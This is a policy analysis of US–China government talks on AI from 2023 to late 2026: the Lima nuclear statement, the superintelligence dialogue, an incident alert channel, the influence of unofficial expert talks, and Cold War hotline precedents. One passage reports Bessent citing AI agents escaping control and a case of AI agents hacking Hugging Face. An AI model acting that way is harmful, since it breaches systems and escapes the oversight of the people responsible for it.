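When Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI but did not settle the purpose of the talks. The White House said afterwards that the two leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through such talks, and China listed a government dialogue on AI among the results of the meeting.

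The delegations met in Geneva six months later. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American team, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their restrictions on technology exports. The Chinese wanted to talk about those restrictions and to give the United Nations the main role in governing AI.

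Both sides complained publicly afterwards, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points out that the Americans also called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both signalled that they wanted to continue. In August 2024, when Biden's national security adviser visited Beijing, the Chinese government said the two sides would hold a second round at an appropriate time.

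The two governments held no second meeting in the next two years, a period that *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, describes as a freeze in direct engagement on AI safety. The disagreement over the agenda is probably the main reason, because China had little to gain from another meeting at which the Americans would not discuss export controls. Time also ran out, as Biden left office in January 2025 and the two countries spent much of that year in a trade war.

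### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi reached one more agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The White House also reported that the leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, a statement too vague to violate. aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with producing the nuclear agreement, while some participants in unofficial talks credit the unofficial talks.

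The promise covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the information a leader would base that decision on. AI could still analyse radar data for signs of an attack, draw up the list of targets and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide would still meet the Lima statement's standard of human control even if all of that information came from software.

Sun Chenghao of CISS has suggested two ways to build on the statement. The two countries could bring in Britain, France and Russia and take the principle to the UN. They could also work out detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks of AI in nuclear systems. The second would do more to fill the gap, but the governments would have to discuss how their command systems work, which China has usually avoided.

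The statement required no change from the United States, whose 2022 review of nuclear policy had already said that a human would remain "in the loop" for such decisions. Washington gained a matching public statement from Beijing, which American officials had asked for that spring.

### Beijing, May 2026

Official talks on AI resumed only after President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but gave no agenda.

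Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was more specific, saying the planned talks on AI "protocols" aimed to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. He counted the talks among the summit's three most important achievements. Their aim was a convenient place to start because it required neither military to give anything up. It was not entirely neutral, though, because one way to pursue it is to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, whose views aisafetychina summarised that month, warned that AI security should not become an excuse for treating open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange as security threats. She added that China would not let Washington bring it into a risk-assessment system that the United States had designed alone.

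Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at a wider agenda, saying the two countries should "check brakes before setting off" and compete to be safer. Neither he nor Bessent mentioned a limit on weapons in these remarks.

At the summit, the leaders also agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In this phrase, "strategic stability" describes the whole relationship, including trade. Chinese officials had long used the term this way, while American specialists used it for a narrower nuclear condition. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the two governments still define it differently.

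Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They took about 18.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent would lead the American side at talks in September, but that the dates, participants and agenda were still undecided. Officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. It was also the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency, but the two governments had already held one in Geneva.

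Bessent's counterpart was He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. By Bessent's account, reported in Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, the two agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency line for AI incidents. Bessent hoped they could reach a common understanding of the main risks, and named AI agents that escape control and non-state actors, particularly in cyberspace. He had in mind a recent case in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI tools. He blamed OpenAI's management for the hack and said that the laboratories could slow down their research at any time.

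That example is more useful than most of the official language because it shows the kind of event an American official wanted to discuss, which involved a private company and no weapon. A dialogue about such cases might do a lot for AI safety but very little to stop the two militaries from misreading each other.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments published the results, and their texts on AI match almost word for word. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The wording is so similar that officials had very probably negotiated it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American version, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese one. The Americans said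 the next exchange would happen "by" November, while the Chinese said "in" November.

The one conspicuous difference is the name for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's text calls it AI throughout. The difference hardly matters in itself, but it is a small reason to be cautious about relying on one government's description of what the other has accepted.

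Before the visit, the political mood was hostile to any such agreement. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, an American AI company, and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. The heads of several AI companies then called for stricter regulation. Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese state-backed media said the warnings were meant to help the United States. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the rhetoric later softened, particularly in Beijing. On 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and work together to guard against misuse of the technology.

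China's list of results also includes an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The list doesn't connect the memorandum to AI, but the memorandum may matter more for military AI than the new dialogue, because it involves the people who would have to explain a stray drone or missile to each other.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

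On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the SI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the American television channel CNBC that they had agreed on something bigger. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length, and he described the agreement in three ways:

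- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These promises differ in how much human involvement they require. Suppose a commander orders an attack by a swarm of drones, which then choose their own targets. Bessent's first wording would require a person to take part in choosing each target, because each choice is a military decision made by AI. Under the last wording, the commander's order is enough. The middle wording could be read either way, depending on whether the "action" is the whole attack or each strike within it.

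"Involved" is also weaker than "in control", the phrase from Lima, because a person who only watches a screen is involved but not in control. The two glossaries differ on whether a person must confirm the target just before a strike.

Bessent did not say what "major" covers. It could mean nuclear use only, any attack on the other country's territory, or the start of a war. Experts from both countries once role-played an incident in which one side's weapon hits the other's aircraft by mistake. The term might well exclude such an incident, because nobody would have planned it as a major action and it would become one only after the pilot had died.

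The Chinese account contains none of the three wordings. Xinhua's readout, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence covers all AI and doesn't mention military decisions. It also gives Xi's view, not something the two presidents agreed. The readout uses explicit wording for joint decisions, as where it reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. It also reports Trump's call for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

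Bessent may still have described a real agreement. Xi's words are compatible with his, and leaders often say things in private that neither press office records. But the Treasury secretary's three versions of an agreement on military operations, given in an interview, are much weaker evidence than the September texts. The agreement is best treated as an American claim about a conversation until Beijing repeats it. By 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) was reporting that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

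It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. In September Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the emergency line. Yet his remarks after the summit, as AsiaOne reports them, and the Chinese readout describe only what the presidents discussed, and neither mentions a separate session on AI between delegations. The two governments kept their promise if a conversation between the presidents counts as an "exchange", but if the promise meant a working session, neither account shows that they kept it. On 23 November Brookings held a public discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel.

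Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The main business is trade. Reuters expects them to deal with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side and the future of their trade truce, which they extended in September by two months from 10 November. Any new AI agreement reached in Miami would probably be between the two countries alone, because the United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

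### Why the Treasury runs the talks

The American delegation came from the White House and the State Department in 2024, but the Treasury leads in 2026, which is odd for talks that now touch on military decisions. The most likely explanation is that Bessent and He already met regularly on trade, and those meetings had helped stabilise the relationship after the tariff war. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports the AI discussion in New York as one item in a round of economic consultations.

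The arrangement has advantages. Vice Premier He Lifeng far outranks the department head who led the Chinese side in Geneva. Bessent sees Trump often and travelled with him to Shenzhen. The trade teams also have their own strong reasons to keep meeting, so the AI talks don't depend on enthusiasm for AI safety. Official nuclear talks had no separate reason to continue, and China suspended them in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

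The link to trade could also become a weakness. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue may end too. Either side could also withhold a meeting on AI to win concessions on tariffs or rare earths. China's commerce ministry said that follow-up work would continue under the trade consultations, so for now the dialogue has no separate channel.

Defence officials have no visible part in the AI talks, and the accounts of the New York session in Global Times and Hong Kong Economic Journal mention none. Military matters are handled separately, through the planned memorandum on crisis communication, and nothing in the September texts requires the two to be linked. That makes the Shenzhen claim harder to rely on, because neither the Treasury nor a vice premier in charge of the economy writes rules for the use of weapons. For the pledge to change anything, the Pentagon and China's Central Military Commission,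 which commands the PLA, would have to put it into their own procedures.

### What the agreements leave out

Export controls on advanced chips are the most obvious omission. They were China's main grievance in Geneva, and the US has since tightened them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to the chips, including access through data centres abroad where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few of them. According to CFR, the new trade board won't take up the matter either, because it seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods".

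A week before the summit, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), argued that Washington was contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. The editorial still supported the dialogue, and Xi went on to meet Trump. In 2024 the dispute over chips had probably helped to end official talks after one session. Two years later China was willing to keep talking despite stricter controls, perhaps because it could now raise its complaints in the parallel trade negotiations.

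The other large gap is conventional war, where no commitment that appears in both governments' texts limits AI. The Lima statement covers only the use of nuclear weapons. Either country could use autonomous drones, systems that propose targets or programs that advise commanders in a conventional war without breaking any of these commitments. Wider international declarations don't fill the gap. China has not endorsed the declaration on responsible military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It joined that year's call to action in The Hague but not the 2024 blueprint from Seoul, and neither country signed the declaration at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

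### Do the statements matter?

Sceptics have plenty of evidence to cite, and Trump does not appear to have given up anything in his agreement with Xi. In September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". About a week after the state visit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026) and announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six American technology companies.

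Sceptics can also cite Bessent's defence of the Shenzhen agreement. He meant to reassure when he said that competition between the two countries would not affect it and, in the same interview, called American technological superiority the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But the agreement restrains very little if both militaries can go on building whatever they had planned.

But in China's system of government, a sentence from Xi gives officials and officers permission to work on a subject they might otherwise avoid. In the nuclear talks, Chinese participants insisted that confidence has to start with leaders, and their own recommendations got nowhere when the leadership disagreed. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that personal diplomacy between the two leaders was important. He added that the emphasis on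 working-level contacts, talks between the militaries and crisis management suggested an effort to make the stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

Other governments can also make use of a public promise. If either country announced a system that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision, they could quote the Lima statement against it. That wouldn't stop a determined government, but it would add to the diplomatic damage. Other governments can't use the Shenzhen claim this way yet, because China could truthfully reply that it never published such a promise.

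The September commitments are more substantial than a promise to be responsible because they require the governments to staff a communication channel and send a delegation, and because any failure to do so can be seen publicly. The record of following through on such commitments is somewhat better for AI than for nuclear weapons. Presidents agreed in 1997 and 2006 to nuclear dialogues that never properly began, whereas both promises to talk about AI led to a meeting, one after six months and the other after four. Neither promise has clearly led to a second meeting. None followed Geneva under Biden, and the governments have yet to show that a November meeting followed the New York session.

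## Whether unofficial talks have changed official policy

Participants in the unofficial talks claim some of the credit for these agreements, especially for the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. For such a claim to be true, an idea from the talks must first reach government, which specialists call transmission. It must then lead officials to do something they would not have done anyway. This second step is much harder to show, and many claims of influence do not address it.

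### Routes into government

Organisers usually start by sending governments written summaries. The American hosts of the nuclear dialogue reported to DTRA and briefed other officials, and Xiao and Zhu write that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams sent reports to their governments. Both series also invited officials, who could pass on what they heard without waiting for a report. Outsiders can see that information reached governments in these ways, but usually not whether anyone used it.

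Some participants take ideas from the talks into office. Roberts, who ran nuclear policy at the Pentagon for four years in the middle of the nuclear series, says one of the series' achievements was helping newly appointed officials learn the subject. Former officials also bring ideas from government into the talks. Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief before he led the American team in the AI dialogue, so where the experts' views match Pentagon policy, those views may have come from the Pentagon.

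Leaders sometimes ask for advice themselves. In 2020 Beijing asked think tanks to suggest subjects for talks with Washington. At that year's review of the nuclear dialogue, the Chinese participants particularly stressed that the dialogue had given their leaders experts who could explain a new American policy or weapon. Such influence may be common, but it is nearly impossible to trace because it changes how leaders understand the other country without necessarily producing a new policy.

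### What would count as proof

A claim that talks changed policy is convincing if it meets four conditions:

- The idea appeared in the talks before officials adopted it.
- A known route carried it to people who could act on it.
- Those people say it mattered, or their papers show that it did.
- No simpler explanation fits the outcome equally well.

The third condition is a little unfair to unofficial talks. Governments like these talks partly because they can disown the results, so an official's silence doesn't prove that the talks had no effect. But most of the claims below come from participants and funders, who have reasons to exaggerate. Dated documents are better evidence than officials' silence or the claims of participants and funders.

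People disagree even about the Cold War, for which far more documents are public. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues that networks of scientists and physicians had an important effect on Soviet arms control policy. Many observers think their influence was negligible and give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

One of the best-known successes claimed for these networks began in August 1985, when the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped his country's underground nuclear tests. President Reagan did not want to join him. American opponents of a test ban said that nobody could verify one, and claimed that the Soviets could make an explosion look 300 times smaller by setting it off in a huge cavern. Instruments near the test sites would help to answer these objections, but Moscow had long resisted admitting foreign inspectors.

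That October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, met the American physicist Frank von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen. Velikhov told him that the Soviet Union would let a foreign group set up seismometers around its main test site in Kazakhstan. An account co-written by Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, calls this "an astonishing reversal". Cochran was already promoting a similar plan, and at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986 he proposed jointly run stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend and then signed an agreement.

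NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the project was meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. The same day, the Soviet Communist Party leadership formally backed the scientists' agreement. Its resolution, the CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations* (1986), put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and ordered an interview with him in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations.

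The effects in Washington came more slowly. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to suspend American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviets did the same. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked on the measure. It took another six years to win enough support in the Senate, and a moratorium became law in October 1992. The law also required the government to negotiate a complete ban, which led to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. This history comes from *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026) by von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, who all took part in the scientists' exchanges and describe the effect of Soviet openness on the House as "dramatic".

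The route to the Soviet leadership is unusually clear. Velikhov had accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in 1984 and became a close adviser. The party resolution also provides written evidence of a kind that most claims of influence lack. But Gorbachev had stopped testing two months before the Copenhagen conversation, and Velikhov could already say when he arrived there that Moscow would admit foreigners. The scientists gave Gorbachev a practical way to pursue and advertise a policy he had already chosen. In July 1986 an international panel of scientists urged him in person to extend the moratorium beyond 6 August, according to a newspaper report, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, and he did, but he had also extended it before.

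The project's effect on American policy is more doubtful. It probably helped in the House, since Paine gave it a route into Congress and the vote came only weeks after the seismologists arrived. The Los Angeles Times editorial *It's Encouraging* noted that Moscow approved the project shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verifying a test ban. However, according to van der Vink and Paine, official negotiators had been renegotiating the verification of two older testing treaties since 1982. They also argue that opponents of a ban misrepresented the technical uncertainties in order to keep testing, and better data would not have persuaded them. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, similarly describe unreliable monitoring as both a reason for distrust and a pretext for delay. The collapse of the Soviet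 Union, which came before the moratorium became law, is a simpler explanation for the change in the Senate.

The scientists therefore deserve credit for getting foreign instruments onto Soviet territory and for weakening one argument against a test ban, but not for ending American testing.

The same circle of scientists had a clearer success five years later. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov. Neff suggested diluting uranium from surplus warheads and selling it as fuel for power stations. Mikhailov, who soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy, liked the idea, and officials in the Clinton administration took it up. From 1993 to 2013, uranium from about 20,000 warheads supplied roughly half the fuel for American reactors.

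This account also comes from von Hippel and colleagues, and von Hippel and Cochran helped organise the workshops. But Neff's proposal was so specific that it is easy to trace how it led to a $17 billion trade. A general principle, such as keeping humans in control, is much harder to trace because many people can arrive at it independently.

### The advice that Beijing refused

Velikhov was advising a leader who already wanted to stop nuclear tests. The Chinese experts in the DTRA dialogue recommended official nuclear talks, apparently unanimously, but the Party leadership did not already favor them and refused.

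The Americans knew about this advice only from Chinese participants, who may have overstated their support to please them. Roberts seems to believe them, though, and writes that by 2018 the experts' advice on official talks was clearly "falling on deaf ears in Beijing". If so, the advice reached China's leaders but didn't persuade them. The Chinese team was senior enough that lack of access can't have been the main problem. Roberts mentions that Chinese experts were sometimes unsympathetic to their leaders' worst-case thinking. Leaders who expect official talks to become a means of pressure won't necessarily change their minds because their experts found the unofficial ones useful.

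The US government also ignored much of what American participants in the talks learned, such as why its assurances about missile defence did not convince Chinese analysts. Roberts writes that US policy "has not been adaptive to insights gained in these meetings". The government did not revise those assurances or work out an approach to arms control that might have attracted China.

Roberts still judges the dialogue a success and says it informed policy in both countries, on the American side partly through "a few trial balloons". He doesn't say what they were or what became of them. Yao, the retired Chinese general, thinks the meetings improved the advice both governments received. Li Bin goes further and says that exchanges among experts significantly helped to prepare the 1996 test ban treaty and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. But he credits official and unofficial talks together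 and gives no example of an idea that came from the unofficial ones.

The most likely case of unofficial talks with China influencing official policy is the glossary of the five recognised nuclear powers, which Chinese participants traced to their earlier work on terminology. The timing fits, and the participants had the necessary connections. Only their own account supports the claim, but it is believable because a glossary didn't require Beijing to reveal anything about its weapons. Official talks might have required that, and on that subject the experts' advice was not enough to change policy.

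### Where the 2024 statement came from

The Brookings–Tsinghua group first described its discussions publicly in December 2020, after three rounds. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) listed four subjects: targets that AI weapons should never attack, human oversight, limits on training data, and international rules. Both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons needed "appropriate human oversight or control". Neither of the publication's two essays proposed a rule on launching nuclear weapons.

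In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. That October, the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* repeated the commitment for the United States alone.

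The group's own statement on nuclear weapons came later. In Brookings' article on laying the groundwork for official talks, published between February and May 2024, the American organisers reported a common understanding about who must make the final decision. The experts may have reached it well before then, because they kept most of their work private. These are the published versions:

| Date | Who | What humans should control | Does it cover the information behind a nuclear decision? |
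|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Brookings–Tsinghua group | AI-enabled weapons in general | It doesn't mention nuclear decisions |
| July 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| October 2022 | Pentagon | The same actions, when a US president decides to start or stop using nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Early 2024 | Brookings–Tsinghua group | "The final decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
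| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |

The Lima wording is closer to the experts' version than to Washington's own policy. The Lima and expert texts cover only the decision itself, whereas the American and allied texts also cover the information that leads to it. This resemblance is the best evidence that the experts influenced the Lima wording, but it is not very strong. American negotiators could have arrived at the same wording by dropping the part about information, which China would have been reluctant to discuss, and the phrase "maintain human control" was already in the allied text of 2022.

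An official route is also well documented. Before the Woodside summit in November 2023, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said the White House wanted to talk to China about limits on AI in nuclear command (Breaking Defense, *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023). The summit produced no agreement on this. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* cites a report that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, would keep discussing the issue with Wang Yi, China's top foreign affairs official.

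In the summer of 2024, Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American team in Geneva, said that keeping autonomous systems away from nuclear launch decisions was "a long-stated U.S. policy". China was still refusing to commit to the same policy, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. It made that commitment in Lima a few months later.

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. He recalls that the Chinese were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would also have to take a different position from Russia. Sullivan calls unofficial talks valuable but doesn't credit them with the statement.

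The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) instead says the leaders were building on their governments' AI dialogue and their support for each other's UN resolutions. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) also treats the statement as the most significant result of otherwise modest official discussions.

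The participants' claims vary in strength. Kahl says only that the presidents endorsed a principle the experts had agreed on. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further, saying that five years of unofficial discussions laid "the groundwork" for the decision. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps to fund the talks, said at the Brookings webinar in January 2025 that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". That is hard to believe, since the glossaries came out only three months before Lima, and the United States had been seeking an agreement since at least the previous November. Jack Shanahan makes the boldest claim, that only years of unofficial dialogue made the statement possible.

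The four conditions favour the US government as the source of the idea. American officials published the principle before the experts did, raised it with Beijing through their own channels, and describe the statement as the result of those negotiations. Kahl ran the Pentagon's policy office when the 2022 review came out, which makes it even more likely that the American experts took the idea from government policy.

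This explains why the United States wanted the statement but not why China accepted it. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." He would not speak for the Chinese.

Unofficial talks might have helped here. Lawfare's article suggests that one obstacle in 2023 was "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Chinese officials might have trusted the idea more if Chinese experts had examined it and told them they agreed with it. The Tsinghua team was reporting to the government and had the connections to make that case. But no public Chinese document or official testimony shows that it did, and Beijing may have concluded that it was giving up little by making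 the promise. The experts' influence on China's acceptance is plausible but unproven, and Shanahan's claim goes well beyond the evidence.

The group has a somewhat better claim to have helped start the official AI talks. In December 2020 Fu and Allen both argued for discussions between the governments, three years before the presidents agreed to hold them. Fu was a former vice foreign minister, so she knew the people who would have to decide. By 2023, though, the release of ChatGPT and its successors had put AI on governments' agendas, and the two presidents had little need for experts to persuade them to discuss it.

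### Trust from below or from above

In the early nuclear meetings, the Americans thought that confidence builds up from working-level cooperation, while the Chinese thought it has to begin with leaders. By 2020 views no longer divided so neatly by country. In Roberts's volume, Lewis Dunn, an American, calls a shared vision among leaders "the most critical starting point", because it gives each country's officials their "marching orders". Experts from both countries were divided over whether official talks could begin without a clear commitment from both presidents. A Chinese paper published by Tsinghua CISS also allows for progress that starts below the leaders, and describes unofficial talks as a way to develop a consensus among experts that "can eventually support official talks".

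The record since 2023 fits the Chinese view better, at least on how official talks begin. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had been meeting for four years before the presidents agreed at Woodside to hold government talks, and *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (Harjani 2024) traces the Geneva meeting directly to that summit. The experts kept meeting after official talks lapsed, but the governments resumed only after Trump and Xi ordered a new dialogue in May 2026. Ryan Hass said on the Brookings podcast that summer that the two leaders announced the dialogue knowing they would meet again in September, so their officials would have to show some progress by then.

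The Cold War case followed much the same order. Gorbachev had stopped nuclear tests before the scientists signed their agreement, and their project moved quickly because it suited him.

Orders from leaders are not enough, however. Both presidents had asked for the Geneva meeting, but by Hass's account it went badly for lack of preparation. The Lima statement took Sullivan and his Chinese counterparts more than a year of work after the presidents failed to agree on it at Woodside. Officials very probably negotiated the September 2026 texts on AI beforehand too. In these cases officials were carrying out their leaders' instructions, whereas the American theory was that cooperation at lower levels would gradually change leaders' minds.

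The American theory better explains why the unofficial talks have lasted, since personal ties helped the experts keep meeting when US–China relations were at their worst. But the confidence they built in each other seems to have stayed largely among the experts, and it did not prevent the two-year gap in official talks after Geneva.

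## What a warning channel for AI incidents needs in order to work

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The published agreement on it is one sentence long, and older hotlines suggest what the two governments would have to add. Their history of unanswered calls suggests that the channel is most likely to fail because one side does not answer.

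### What the governments have published

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented the system as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty. The American side kept chip export controls out of the talks. China's account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal.

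Four days later a New York Times reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether Beijing had agreed to an emergency line. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, would not confirm it. He pointed the reporter to earlier announcements and suggested asking the department in charge, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线* (2026). By 26 September both governments had announced "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports. The announcement came less than a week after the public proposal, so officials had probably agreed on the principle and left the details for later.

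In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that it would cover incidents involving each country's own models. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), an account of the same speech for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, covers the AI dialogue but leaves out the channel.

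Da Wei, director of Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, told Chinese state television that the arrangement was especially important. He called it a notification mechanism, which could imply a duty to report. The published texts provide a line of communication that either side may use, but they don't require either side to report anything.

They also don't define an incident or set a deadline for replying. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have announced since that the channel is working.

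### Three Cold War precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters to President Kennedy took up to 12 hours to reach Washington in full. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled giving urgent telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. The two governments signed a hotline agreement on 20 June 1963 and had the line in service by 30 August. It used a pair of teleprinter links rather than telephones because written messages are harder to misunderstand than speech and give leaders time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour.

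The US–Soviet hotline had its first serious use in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the two leaders exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it, and President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but could not tell their purpose, and an AI warning would also have to supply that kind of missing information.

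The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger between American and Soviet warships, which had been shadowing each other, aiming guns and sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep their distance, banned mock attacks and gave crews a common set of signals. Naval officers also met every year to review what had gone wrong. Dangerous encounters became much less frequent but did not stop. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The annual reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, partly because both navies wanted to keep their sailors safe.

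In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which began work on 1 April 1988. Duty officers in Washington and Moscow use them to exchange standard messages, such as advance notice of missile launches. The centres were built for routine messages, and leaders kept the hotline for crises. Under the New START treaty alone, the centres handled more than 25,000 notifications. Russia stopped sending New START notifications in 2023 but continued to give notice of missile launches under an older agreement, although relations were at their worst in decades.

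The centres are also the closest precedent for an AI warning channel. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use them for messages about dangerous activity in computer networks, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used that link to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Moscow received the message, but the link gave Washington no way to make it admit to anything.

### The six parts

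These precedents suggest six parts for an AI channel, in roughly the order officials would have to build them.

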